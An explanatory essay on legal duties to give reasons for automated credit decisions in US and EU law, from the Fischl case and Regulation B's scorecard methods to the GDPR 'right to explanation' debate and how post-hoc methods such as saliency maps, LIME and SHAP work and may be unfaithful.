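# Legal duties to explain automated decisions, and the reliability of post-hoc explanation methods

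## What the law asks to be explained, and what an explanation method produces

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer model makes wholly or mainly by itself, such as refusing a loan because the applicant's credit score is too low. Since the 1970s, laws in the United States, and later in Europe, have required lenders and some other organisations to explain certain such decisions to the people they affect. Many newer models are so complex that nobody can follow how they get from an applicant's data to an answer, so researchers and software firms have built methods that produce explanations afterwards, from outside the model. Experiments have since cast doubt on whether these explanations describe what the models do, and it is unclear how an explanation that doesn't would help the person who receives it.

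### What a refused applicant needs an explanation for

In September 1980 Terry Fischl, a 27-year-old salesman in New Orleans, applied for a $12,000 loan towards a $15,000 BMW. The lender, General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), obtained his credit report, which contained two mistakes. It listed one of his two current jobs as a past job, and it showed an account in good standing with the retailer Sears as only a credit inquiry. GMAC's credit supervisor thought that Fischl's credit history was too short and that he had never kept up monthly payments as large as the car would require. Fischl was paying $564.80 a month on a mortgage, but GMAC's system did not count mortgage payments. The company refused the loan in a form letter that gave a single reason, "credit references are insufficient". On the letter, GMAC had marked "disclosure inapplicable" beside the question of whether it had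 used information from outside sources.

In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled for a man whose credit application had been refused. A person had made the decision, but the American duty to give reasons also covers decisions made by computer. The court held that the reason Fischl was given was too vague to help him improve his application, correct misinformation in his record or guard against discrimination. It took those three purposes from the Senate report on the 1976 law that created the duty. European law adds a fourth, letting people contest the decision. All four depend on the explanation being true, though not in quite the same way.

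Correcting wrong data is the simplest use of an explanation. An applicant who learns that her employment record counted against her knows which line of her credit report to check. If GMAC had named employment when the actual reason was something else, Fischl would have found a real mistake, had it corrected, and been refused again.

Reasons for a denial can also help an applicant succeed next time, which researchers call recourse. The Senate report gave examples of useful reasons, such as a short residence in the area, a recent change of job, or too much existing debt. A person can act on any of these. But if the lender's model based its decision on something else, she may spend a year paying down a debt that did not affect the decision.

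To contest a decision, an applicant needs to know what to argue against. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, gives people whose creditworthiness a lender has assessed by automated means the right to receive a clear explanation, express their own point of view and request a review. It applies from 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023). An applicant who receives a false reason will use her review to rebut an argument the lender never relied on, and the lender may have picked that reason because it is hard to rebut. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, stress that a bank and the customer it has turned down are opponents. Unlike a company that builds a skin cancer detection tool for doctors, a bank that expects a challenge has no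 incentive to make its system understandable.

The remaining purpose, exposing discrimination, is meant to take effect before any applicant opens a letter. The senators' idea was that lenders who know they must explain themselves will think twice about discriminating. An officer of one lender described how this feels from the inside, in a remark that appears in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023): the duty makes developers ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world that they rely on a given variable. That is a good question to have to answer, but it has force only if the variable in the model is the one that ends up in the notice. (Other analysts, whom the same paper cites, doubt that the notices help consumers much, because they seldom contain anything a person can act on.)

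Policy documents often name trust as a further aim of explanations, but a false explanation can also produce trust. Bordt and colleagues point out that someone who must explain her decisions to the same people for years has a reason to get the explanations right, since those people will lose confidence in her if she makes errors. A loan refusal is usually a single exchange, so a convincing but false explanation may satisfy the applicant and she may have no later occasion to find out.

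The legal texts require explanations to be true. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, quotes the official interpretations of the American rule, under which the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender's real reason is not on the standard form, the lender may not tick the closest one instead. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), an entry in the National Consumer Law Center's library, but the withdrawal did not change the rule it quotes. In Europe, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a ruling about credit scores, similarly states that the person must learn the procedure and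 principles "actually applied" to her data.

Neither text requires a complete account. An American lender must give the principal reasons, and the official commentary on the rule suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The European court held that simply handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The standard for an explanation method is therefore modest in one respect, since the method may leave out nearly everything about the model as long as the few things it includes are right.

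### Models that people can read, and models that they cannot

Some models are easy to explain. A scorecard, the traditional form of credit model, gives points for each characteristic and adds them up. If an applicant gets 12 points for two years in a job and would have got 30 for ten, anyone with the card can see that her shorter employment lowered her score by 18 points. Such a model is inherently interpretable, meaning that its own rules or weights serve as its explanation. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, puts decision trees and ordinary regression models in the same class.

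A model is a black box when a person cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, this can happen because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. For example, a simple scorecard that a credit bureau refuses to disclose is a black box to the applicant, but the bureau understands it and could explain it if a court ordered it to. A model that combines thousands of decision trees may be a black box to the bureau as well, and a court order would not make it understandable.

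A lender with a complex model can use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Typically, the method runs the model on altered versions of the applicant's data and tracks how the output changes. Some methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution (LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods, and a saliency map is the equivalent for images). An attribution might show that an applicant's low income weighed heavily in the refusal. A counterfactual explanation might show that the applicant would have got the loan with €10,000 more income. These methods appeal to lenders because they place no limit on the model's complexity and do not require the lender to disclose the model.

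The usefulness of an explanation also depends on how much of the model it covers. A local explanation covers one decision, such as that an applicant failed because of her short employment. A global explanation covers the whole model, for example that employment counts for more than income across all applicants. A scorecard provides both, since its table of points is the global explanation and one applicant's points are the local one. With a black box, the two are produced separately, and either can be wrong on its own. Different purposes of the law also require different kinds of explanation. Fischl needed a local explanation to find the error in his file. But a woman who suspects that a lender treats women worse will learn little from the reasons for her own decision, even if they are accurate, because finding the pattern requires comparing her case with others.

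Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, say that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, the weights that a language model places on different words, which researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it. In lending, a scorecard might have three hundred overlapping characteristics, and no loan officer could follow it even though the score is a simple sum.

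### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually did, from plausibility, which is how convincing a person finds it. The commentary on the American credit rule gives an example of an explanation that is faithful but not very plausible. If the age of the applicant's car was a reason for refusing her a loan, the lender must say so, even though she may not see what her car has to do with repaying it. If the lender wrote "insufficient income" instead, the explanation would be unfaithful, but she would probably believe it.

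An explanation can go wrong in this second way and still match most of the model's predictions. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone with an old car, and most people with old cars in the lender's records also have low incomes. A surrogate model, which is a simple model that imitates the complex one, could be built on income alone. It would predict most of the refusals correctly but give the wrong reason every time. Rudin makes the same point about models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Such a model may use only age and criminal history, but both are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so an explanation based on race could match its predictions closely while wrongly implying that the model used race. Someone could also build an explanation that hides a model's use of such a variable.

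Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. They also reject testing faithfulness by whether explanations help people make better decisions, since an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer.

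Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A lender might wrongly refuse a reliable payer because her file lists her current job as a past one, and truthfully tell her that her employment record was the reason. The explanation is accurate even though the decision is wrong, and it tells her what she needs to know. An explanation method that left out the model's mistakes and gave the reasons a sensible lender would have had would be more plausible, but it would hide the one fact that could help her.

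Jacovi and Goldberg think that perfect faithfulness is a "unicorn", since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and they propose measuring the degree of faithfulness instead of giving a yes or no. That seems right for engineering, but it is hard to reconcile with a legal duty owed to each person individually. Rudin observes that a surrogate which agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and an applicant cannot know which group she is in. Bordt and colleagues argue that for a complicated model there may be no single true reason to report, only different ways of dividing up the credit among the inputs. If they are right, a rule that requires disclosure of the factors "actually considered" presupposes a fact that does not exist for some models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis,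 still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly and must use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions.

### Three links in one claim

It is tempting to join all this into a single story, in which the law demanded explanations, industry supplied tools that produced convincing falsehoods, and everybody carried on as if the duty had been met. The story is really a chain of three claims:

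1. Legal demand created the explanation tools.
2. The tools proved unfaithful.
3. Regulators, courts and companies treated the duties as met all the same.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. The tools could be just as unfaithful if engineers had built them only to find faults in their own models. Phillips and colleagues say that laws motivated the drive for explanation methods "in part", alongside a wish for trustworthy systems. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* attributes a market for compliance tools to the American credit rule, but suggests that the rule may also have had a different effect, leading lenders to prefer models they could read.

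The second link could hold for one method but not another, or for complex models but not simple ones. Even if it always held, the third link would fail if a regulator responded by rejecting the explanations.

The third link does not require a tool. Bordt and colleagues repeat an earlier warning from the technology law scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that explanation duties may become a box-ticking exercise that gives a misleading appearance of compliance. Something close to that had already happened to Fischl, with no software involved. The trial judge found that GMAC had done its duty because "credit references are insufficient" resembled an entry on the regulator's model checklist. The Fifth Circuit reversed that finding in June 1983, nearly three years after the letter and long after Fischl had borrowed the $12,000 from a local bank at a lower interest rate.

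## Reasons for credit refusal in the United States, 1974 to 2015

The statutory duty that GMAC broke in Terry Fischl's case had been in force since March 1977. It comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added a right for refused applicants to receive reasons, and extended the ban to race, religion, age and several other grounds. It left the details to the Federal Reserve Board, the governing body of the US central bank, which wrote the rules known as Regulation B.

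### How the right to reasons became law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 already required a lender that refused an applicant because of a credit report to name the credit bureau that supplied it. Representative Leonor Sullivan said in 1975 that applicants went to the bureau, read their records and found nothing adverse, because the lender had not told them which entry led to the refusal. Her comments are in *H.R. 6516* (1976), the White House file on the bill that became the 1976 law.

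Sullivan asked the House banking committee to give refused applicants a right to know the reason, but the proposal failed on an 18 to 18 tie. Critics on the committee had objected that every family grocery would have to write letters explaining why it refused a casual customer credit for Sunday shopping. Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve was creating a similar right by regulation. A circular from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (1976) shows that Regulation B already provided for a statement of reasons when a lender denied or terminated credit. Sullivan wanted the right in the statute so that no lender could challenge the Federal Reserve Board's power to require it.

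The Senate banking committee added the requirement to give reasons, for the purposes that the Fifth Circuit later relied on in Fischl's case. The committee also argued that giving reasons could benefit lenders. Some lenders had begun to do so voluntarily and found that applicants then corrected or completed their applications, which often led to a profitable loan. Because these lenders had chosen to give reasons, their experience was weak evidence about other lenders, but it did counter the complaint that giving reasons could only cost lenders money.

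Lenders testified that giving written reasons for every refusal would be expensive, and consumer representatives replied that the lenders' estimates were too high. The general counsel of the federal Office of Consumer Affairs thought the extra cost would be negligible, since nearly all the lenders concerned already had to send notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The senators compromised by letting a lender either send reasons with every refusal or tell applicants that they could ask for them.

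The Senate bill called for only a "concise indication" of the applicant's deficiencies, and the committee thought a short checklist would do. One sample letter in its report listed seven items to mark, including "time in residence", "credit references too new" and "other". Negotiators from the two chambers changed the requirement to "specific reasons" in the final text. They also addressed the grocery objection by letting lenders with 150 or fewer applications a year give their reasons orally. The House approved the final text by 384 votes to 3, according to Voteview's *94th Congress > House > Vote 677* (1976).

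The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* require a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender sends only a notice of the right to reasons, the applicant has 60 days to request them and the lender then has 30 days to provide them. A lender that breaks the rules owes the applicant any actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But the statute protects a lender that follows an official interpretation by the Board in good faith, even if a court later finds the interpretation invalid. Lenders therefore had an incentive to want the Board's guidance on how to choose which reasons to give.

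### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

Scorecards were spreading among large lenders while Congress debated the bill. The Senate report described scorecards that rated applicants on eight to twelve characteristics, and printed figures from one large retailer for spring 1974. About 10 per cent of the money owed by customers who had scored 180 to 189 was two to eight months overdue, compared with 2 per cent for those who had scored 330 or more. Some senators disliked judging an applicant by the record of earlier customers who resembled her, but the majority thought a carefully made scorecard was fairer than a loan officer's impressions.

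It is harder to identify the reason for a refusal than to see how a scorecard produces a total, because the applicant failed on the total, and every factor on which she scored below the maximum reduced it. The 1976 statute does not address this problem, but in 1982 the Board issued an interpretation of Regulation B that described two ways to choose which factors to report. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reports the factors on which she falls furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

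Suppose that a scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 200, and that the lender reports the two largest shortfalls.

| | Income | Residence | Credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 50 | 55 | 60 | 165 |
| Average of those who barely passed | 75 | 60 | 67 | 202 |
| Her shortfall against them | 25 | 5 | 7 | 37 |
| Average of all applicants | 70 | 80 | 88 | 238 |
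| Her shortfall against them | 20 | 25 | 28 | 73 |

By the first method her reasons are income and credit history. By the second they are credit history and residence, and income disappears from the notice, although it was by far her largest shortfall against the people who barely got a loan. Her file, the scorecard and the decision are the same in both cases. (With only three factors a lender could simply list them all, but with eight to twelve it has to leave some out.)

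Both lists are arithmetically correct. A scorecard adds points, so a group's average total is the sum of its average points on each factor. The gap between that total and the applicant's is therefore the sum of her shortfalls on each factor, which is 37 points in one list (25 + 5 + 7) and 73 in the other (20 + 25 + 28). The method assigns every point of the gap to exactly one factor, without approximation. It works even if the points for a factor rise unevenly, as long as they don't depend on another factor.

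The subtraction is no longer exact when factors interact. Suppose a different model gives 20 extra points to people who have both a high income and a long residence, and an applicant has neither. She would not earn those points by raising her income alone or by lengthening her residence alone. The model does not specify how many of the 20 points she lost because of each factor, so dividing them between income and residence requires a further rule. Shapley values, a later and widely used method, provide one.

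Even a simple scorecard does not specify the reference group, meaning the people with whom the applicant is compared, so somebody has to choose it. One method compares the applicant with people who only just got a loan, and the other with the lender's usual applicants. If the lender raises its pass mark, a new set of people barely passes, and the first method may give different reasons to an applicant whose file has not changed. If the lender advertises in a richer neighbourhood, the average of all applicants may move, which affects the second method instead.

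The first method seems closer to what the senators wanted, since it compares a refused applicant with people who succeeded, but she could act on the reasons it produces and still fail. If she raised her income and credit history to the averages of those who barely passed, she would have 197 points and the lender would refuse her again. Raising her credit history and residence to the averages of all applicants would give her 218 points, 18 more than she needed.

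The Federal Reserve Board never made lenders use one method. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity; Revision of Regulation B; Official Staff Commentary* (1985) proposed gathering the Board's existing interpretations into a single commentary, which still contains the two methods almost word for word. They now appear in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* because Congress moved responsibility for the regulation to that new agency. The Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) put the transfer into effect. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one. This standard is loose because the two methods can disagree about which factors matter most.

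It is also hard to reconcile with another rule in the same commentary, which forbids a lender to omit any principal reason for the refusal. In the example, one approved method ranks income as the main reason, while the other leaves it out of the top two. A lender that would rather not discuss income could choose the second method and still follow the commentary.

### What the notice may leave out

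The applicant is unlikely to learn any of this from her letter. Lenders need not say how or why a factor counted, so the notice in the example may consist of the words "income" and "credit history". The lender need not tell her that she was 35 points short or whom it compared her with. If she applied to two lenders with identical scorecards and pass marks but different methods for choosing reasons, she would get two different lists and have no way to reconcile them.

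The advice that more than four reasons are unlikely to help has a sensible purpose, since a list of all twelve factors would not tell the applicant which ones mattered. But it makes the ranking more important, because factors below fourth place will usually be left out of the notice, and a change of reference group can move a factor into or out of the top four.

The rules are stricter about where the reasons come from. Some lenders use a scorecard first and then have a loan officer review the application. If the applicant passes the scorecard but the officer refuses her, the CFPB commentary requires reasons from the officer's review, even if the scorecard covered the same factors. If her score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal, and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy must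 name the bankruptcy. Lenders therefore can't use the subtraction to explain refusals they made on other grounds.

The ban on ticking the closest reason on a standard form serves the same purpose. Regulation B includes sample forms, and a lender that uses them properly is safe from liability over the form of its notice. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011), which revised these forms, repeated that they were only illustrations and that lenders could change them without losing this protection.

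### Key factors under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Since 2011 many refused applicants have received a second list, which gives the main factors that lowered their credit score. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the financial crisis, amended the FCRA to require this. A lender that uses a credit score in refusing someone must disclose the score, its date and supplier, the range of possible scores, and up to four "key factors" that lowered the score. The limit rises to five if one of the factors is the number of inquiries, which are requests by lenders and others to see the person's credit report.

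Lenders asked the Federal Reserve Board to let them report only factors with a substantial effect, and one commenter wanted every factor disclosed. The Board answered that the statute requires the top four, whether or not their effect was substantial. Someone with a very good score may therefore be given four key factors that each lowered it by a few points. The score may also have had little influence on the refusal, because the Board treats a lender as having used a score unless it played no role in the decision.

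A credit bureau's key factors explain an applicant's score, while the ECOA reasons explain the lender's decision. A lender that buys scores from a bureau may pass on the bureau's list of key factors, since the bureau is best placed to know what lowered the score. But the bureau does not know why the lender refused the loan. Under the U.S. Code (2022), the lender must state in the notice that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the applicant the specific reasons for it.

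The specific reasons for a refusal sometimes match the key factors in the applicant's credit score. But a lender may also refuse an applicant because of her income, employment or residence, which may have nothing to do with her score. In *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, Ammermann (2013), an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, made this point to banks and warned that a lender cannot meet its ECOA duty by referring to the key factors in general terms. Under the CFPB commentary, too, disclosing the key factors does not replace giving specific reasons.

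Lenders usually put their own list of reasons and the credit bureau's list in one letter, and an applicant could easily act on the wrong one even when both were accurate. If a lender refused her for low income and the bureau's list mentioned too many inquiries, she might stop applying for credit for six months, improve her score and be refused again for low income.

Ammermann wrote that the violations examiners commonly found often involved lenders giving inaccurate, ambiguous or confusing statements of their principal reasons for refusing credit. She gave no figures, so it is unclear how many applicants this affected, or whether a scorecard or a loan officer had made the decisions.

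## The dispute over a right to explanation in the GDPR, 1995 to 2018

European law began regulating automated decisions through data protection law, the rules on what organisations may do with information about people. Unlike the American duty to give reasons, these rules apply beyond credit, but they are much vaguer about what a person should receive. After the EU rewrote them in 2016, lawyers and computer scientists disagreed for two years about whether the new rules gave people any right to an explanation.

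### The right to know the logic, from 1995

The EU first regulated automated decisions in its Data Protection Directive of 1995. The directive entitled people to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automated processing of their data, at least when a computer alone made a decision that significantly affected them. *The Explainability of Automated Decision-Making* (Cotogni, 2024) traces the directive's later history.

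A directive takes effect through national laws, and these differed widely, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi showed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). French law required companies to disclose the general logic and the types of data they used, but not the full weight of each factor. British law exempted trade secrets. Austria's data protection commission once said that a person could learn both the criteria and their weights, unless trade secrets prevented it. In another case it found there was no individual decision to explain, because the company had judged the person on the basis of a peer group.

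German law went further than the directive and let people ask for the main reasons behind an unfavourable automated decision. But in January 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a large credit bureau, had to tell people which data it had used to score them, but not the weights, the formula or the reference groups. In the American scorecard example, changing the reference group was enough to remove income from an applicant's list of reasons. A German applicant could therefore correct her data but could not work out what had counted most against her. The court also found that SCHUFA's score was only evidence for a decision that a human had made, so it did not rule on how much of the logic a company must reveal when a decision is automated.

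Few other courts considered the question. Wachter and colleagues concluded that after more than twenty years the right had not proved effective at making automated decisions transparent.

### The provisions of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016, replaced the directive from May 2018. As a regulation, it binds companies directly, without national laws to carry it out. The dispute concerned these provisions:

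| Provision | What it contains | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | A company that collects or obtains a person's data must tell her if it makes automated decisions, and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and "envisaged consequences" for her | Yes |
| Article 15 | She can obtain the same information by asking for it | Yes |
| Article 22 | She has a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Where the GDPR allows them because of a contract or her consent, she can obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision | Yes |
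| Recital 71 | Her safeguards should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" | No |

The GDPR expressly mentions an explanation of a decision only in a recital. Recitals are paragraphs of the preamble that help readers interpret the articles, and nobody can enforce them on their own.

Article 22 applies only if the decision rests "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The European Parliament had wanted to cover "predominantly" automated decisions too, but the final text left that word out. Lawyers also disagreed about whether the article prohibits these decisions, apart from its exceptions, or merely lets people object to them. Under the second reading, a company may make such decisions about anyone who has not objected. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler were still weighing the two readings in *Article 22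 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (2022), four years after the GDPR took effect.

### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

The phrase "right to explanation" became popular through a short workshop paper for machine learning researchers, *EU regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016). Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that someone could tell which inputs matter most, or whether belonging to a minority affects the chance of getting a loan. They presented the law as an opportunity for researchers and pointed to work on measuring each input's influence without examining the model's internal workings.

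Their legal argument was brief, and it changed. The first version relied on the recital. According to Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), a later version relied on Articles 13 and 14 instead, presumably because a recital cannot impose a requirement.

Wachter and colleagues replied that people were confusing a global explanation of how a system works with a local explanation of one decision. A lender can describe its system at any time, but it can explain a decision only after making it. They argued that the GDPR requires only a description of the system, and called this a "right to be informed".

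Wachter and colleagues start their argument from the recital. The EU's highest court had held in 1989 that a recital may help to interpret a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". Article 22 lists human intervention, expressing a view and contesting the decision as safeguards, but not explanation. The GDPR therefore does not expressly grant the right, but it doesn't rule it out, because the article requires "at least" the listed safeguards. Wachter and colleagues accepted that a court could add an explanation to the list.

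They also thought that the omission was deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in the binding article. The Council, which represents the member states, preferred to put it in the recital, and the final text did so. Selbst and Powles thought this history inconclusive, since the negotiators had rejected many proposals for many reasons and may have left explanation out of Article 22 because Articles 13 to 15 already covered it.

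Under Articles 13 and 14, a company normally has to provide the information when it collects a person's data, before it has decided anything. Wachter and colleagues inferred from this timing that "logic involved" must mean the logic of the system in general. Article 15 is harder to reconcile with this reading, because a person can invoke it after a refusal. They answered that Article 15 repeats the wording of the other two articles, so it should have the same meaning, and that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future.

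Selbst and Powles objected that Wachter and colleagues had applied a conclusion about timing to an article where the timing is different. They also pointed out that the 1995 directive offered "knowledge of the logic", while the GDPR requires "meaningful information" about it. They thought Wachter and colleagues had never examined what "meaningful" means.

Selbst and Powles also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Most trained models always give the same output for the same inputs. An applicant who had her own data and a complete explanation of the model could therefore work out her result, even before the company announced it.

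Explaining how a model works also explains each of its decisions if the model is a scorecard with a published table of points. But neither side believed that the GDPR requires a complete explanation, and with a partial one the distinction between explaining the model and explaining a decision still matters. Suppose a lender truthfully says that income has the most influence on its scores, averaged over all applicants. An applicant with a high income whom the model refused because of an unusual combination of debts learns nothing about her own case. Selbst and Powles recognised this problem and answered that such information is not meaningful to her. Their case therefore depends more on how they read "meaningful" than on how models work.

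They proposed to judge an explanation by what the person can do with it. It should make sense to someone without technical training and at least let her exercise her legal rights, such as contesting the decision or finding out whether she has a claim for discrimination. They didn't want the law to require a list of principal factors, as the American credit rule does, because companies might be able to explain a neural network usefully in some other way. But if a technology could not meet the legal standard, they thought companies would have to change it or stop using it.

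Malgieri and Comandé, in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), also defended a right to explanation, which they called a right to "legibility". They observed that people often cannot understand an algorithm even when they know about it, and that sometimes the company using it cannot understand it either. Disclosing such an algorithm would not make it legible to the person it affects.

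The two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Wachter and colleagues wanted people to have a right to an explanation of individual decisions, and recommended adding it to Article 22. They also acknowledged the best argument that the article already contained this right: a person can hardly contest a decision without knowing how the company reached it. This had been a problem in British law under the directive, where people could demand a new decision but had no way to assess the old one. Selbst and Powles conceded that they could not say exactly how far the right extended. They were more worried that a company's lawyers would quote the title of the other paper in court.

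Wachter and colleagues thought it possible but unlikely that a court would read Article 15 as granting a right to an explanation of individual decisions. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on that article, and Loredan wrote in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (2026) that the ruling "arguably confirmed" a right to explanation.

### The "transparency fallacy"

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) asked whether the right was worth having. They feared that the search for it would at best be a distraction and at worst encourage a "transparency fallacy", the mistaken belief that explanations give people control over automated decisions. They compared this fallacy to online consent, which people formally give but which is often meaningless.

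They argued, partly on legal grounds, that the GDPR's rights apply under such narrow conditions that they would often have done little for the people harmed by algorithms in the best-known cases. They also argued that data protection gives rights to individuals, while many of these harms come from how a system classifies groups. They cited the history of finance and credit as an example of how little transparency may achieve, because rights to information there had not reliably led to fair treatment or an effective remedy.

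The other part was technical, and it bears more directly on whether an explanation is true. Edwards and Veale wrote that computer scientists were developing explanation methods partly in response to the law, but that these methods might not supply the "meaningful information" it called for. They saw most promise in explanations that concentrate on the part of a model around one person's case. A company could produce these with a surrogate model, without disclosing trade secrets. Open Rights Group's *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR*, summarising the argument, noted that such explanations give up some accuracy for simplicity. If a lender keeps its original model secret, an applicant it refuses cannot compare the surrogate with that model.

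Edwards and Veale thought that explanations could help people use machine learning systems well, but they put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as the duty to assess risks before using a system and the provisions for certifying good practice. They also wanted regulators and campaign groups to examine whole systems for accuracy and bias. Individual explanations may still be useful, since an audit showing that a system treats most people fairly will not correct a mistake in one applicant's credit file.

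Wachter and Mittelstadt took a more practical approach in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), written with Chris Russell. The paper suggested that companies offer counterfactual explanations even though the law did not require them to.

### The regulators' guidelines and the position in May 2018

The Article 29 Working Party, a body of Europe's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017 and a final version in February 2018. Under the guidelines, a company could not avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the computer produced. The draft required real oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

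Under the guidelines, companies should find simple ways to tell people about "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on in reaching the decision" (quoted in Oxford Law Blogs, 2018). They did not have to give a complex account of the algorithm or disclose it in full. This ruled out the most extreme readings, both that a company could say nothing and that it had to publish its code. But the word "or" left it unclear how specific an explanation had to be. A lender's criteria might be income, employment and credit history for every applicant, whereas the rationale for refusing one applicant would have to include something about her.

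The draft also contained support for both sides of the academic dispute. It stated that Article 15 provides general oversight "rather than a right to an explanation of a particular decision". But it also stated that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis".

Vogl, Farhangi and Casey, in *Rethinking Explainable Machines* (2018), argued that the authorities' guidance had ended the debate over whether the right exists, although the right might not require a complete explanation of each decision. They thought commentators had paid too little attention to enforcement, since the authorities were about to gain strong powers of investigation. Fines could reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. But *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019), which advised designers of large computer systems, still described the disagreement as having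 "just begun".

When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, companies that made fully automated loan decisions knew that they had to provide some explanation and that failing to do so could be expensive. They could not be sure whether a refused applicant was entitled to the reasons for her own refusal, or how much they could withhold as a trade secret.

The GDPR also has no test for whether an explanation is true. A false explanation is presumably not "meaningful", and the regulation requires companies to process data fairly and transparently. But its provisions on automated decisions contain no equivalent of the American requirement that reasons accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The Working Party's draft came closest to a test by saying that companies should provide a mathematical explanation if experts needed one to verify how a decision process works. It did not set out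 how the experts should compare that process with the simpler account the applicant received.

The guidelines also recommended auditing algorithms to show that they perform as intended and do not produce discriminatory or unjustified results (*Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, 2022). Such an audit tests the model rather than the explanations of its decisions, so a lender could pass it and still send applicants reasons that the model never used.

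## How the main explanation methods work

Researchers had published the best-known methods for explaining black-box models before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the black-box model around a single case. SHAP takes the difference between a person's score and the average score of a reference group, and divides it among the inputs. Counterfactual methods search for the nearest case that the model would have decided differently. Users of all these methods have to make choices that the model does not determine, and different choices can produce different explanations of the same decision.

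### Saliency maps

An image-recognition model gives a photograph a score for each possible label, such as "dog". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed ranking the pixels by their influence on one of these scores. This would be easy if the score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, because the largest weights would belong to the most important pixels. A neural network is far more complicated, but close to any one photograph a weighted sum approximates it:

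S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here I is the list of pixel values, b is a constant, and w is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes slightly. To make a map, software computes the gradient in a single backward pass through the network, discards the plus and minus signs, keeps the largest of the three colour values for each pixel, and displays the results as brightness. Without the signs, a viewer cannot tell whether increasing a highlighted pixel's value would raise or lower the score.

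A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss an input that matters a great deal. Suppose a score rises with income up to a cap and then stays flat. For someone well above the cap, the gradient is zero because a slightly different income would not change her score, even though her income earned her all the points available. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a function that equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but reducing x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

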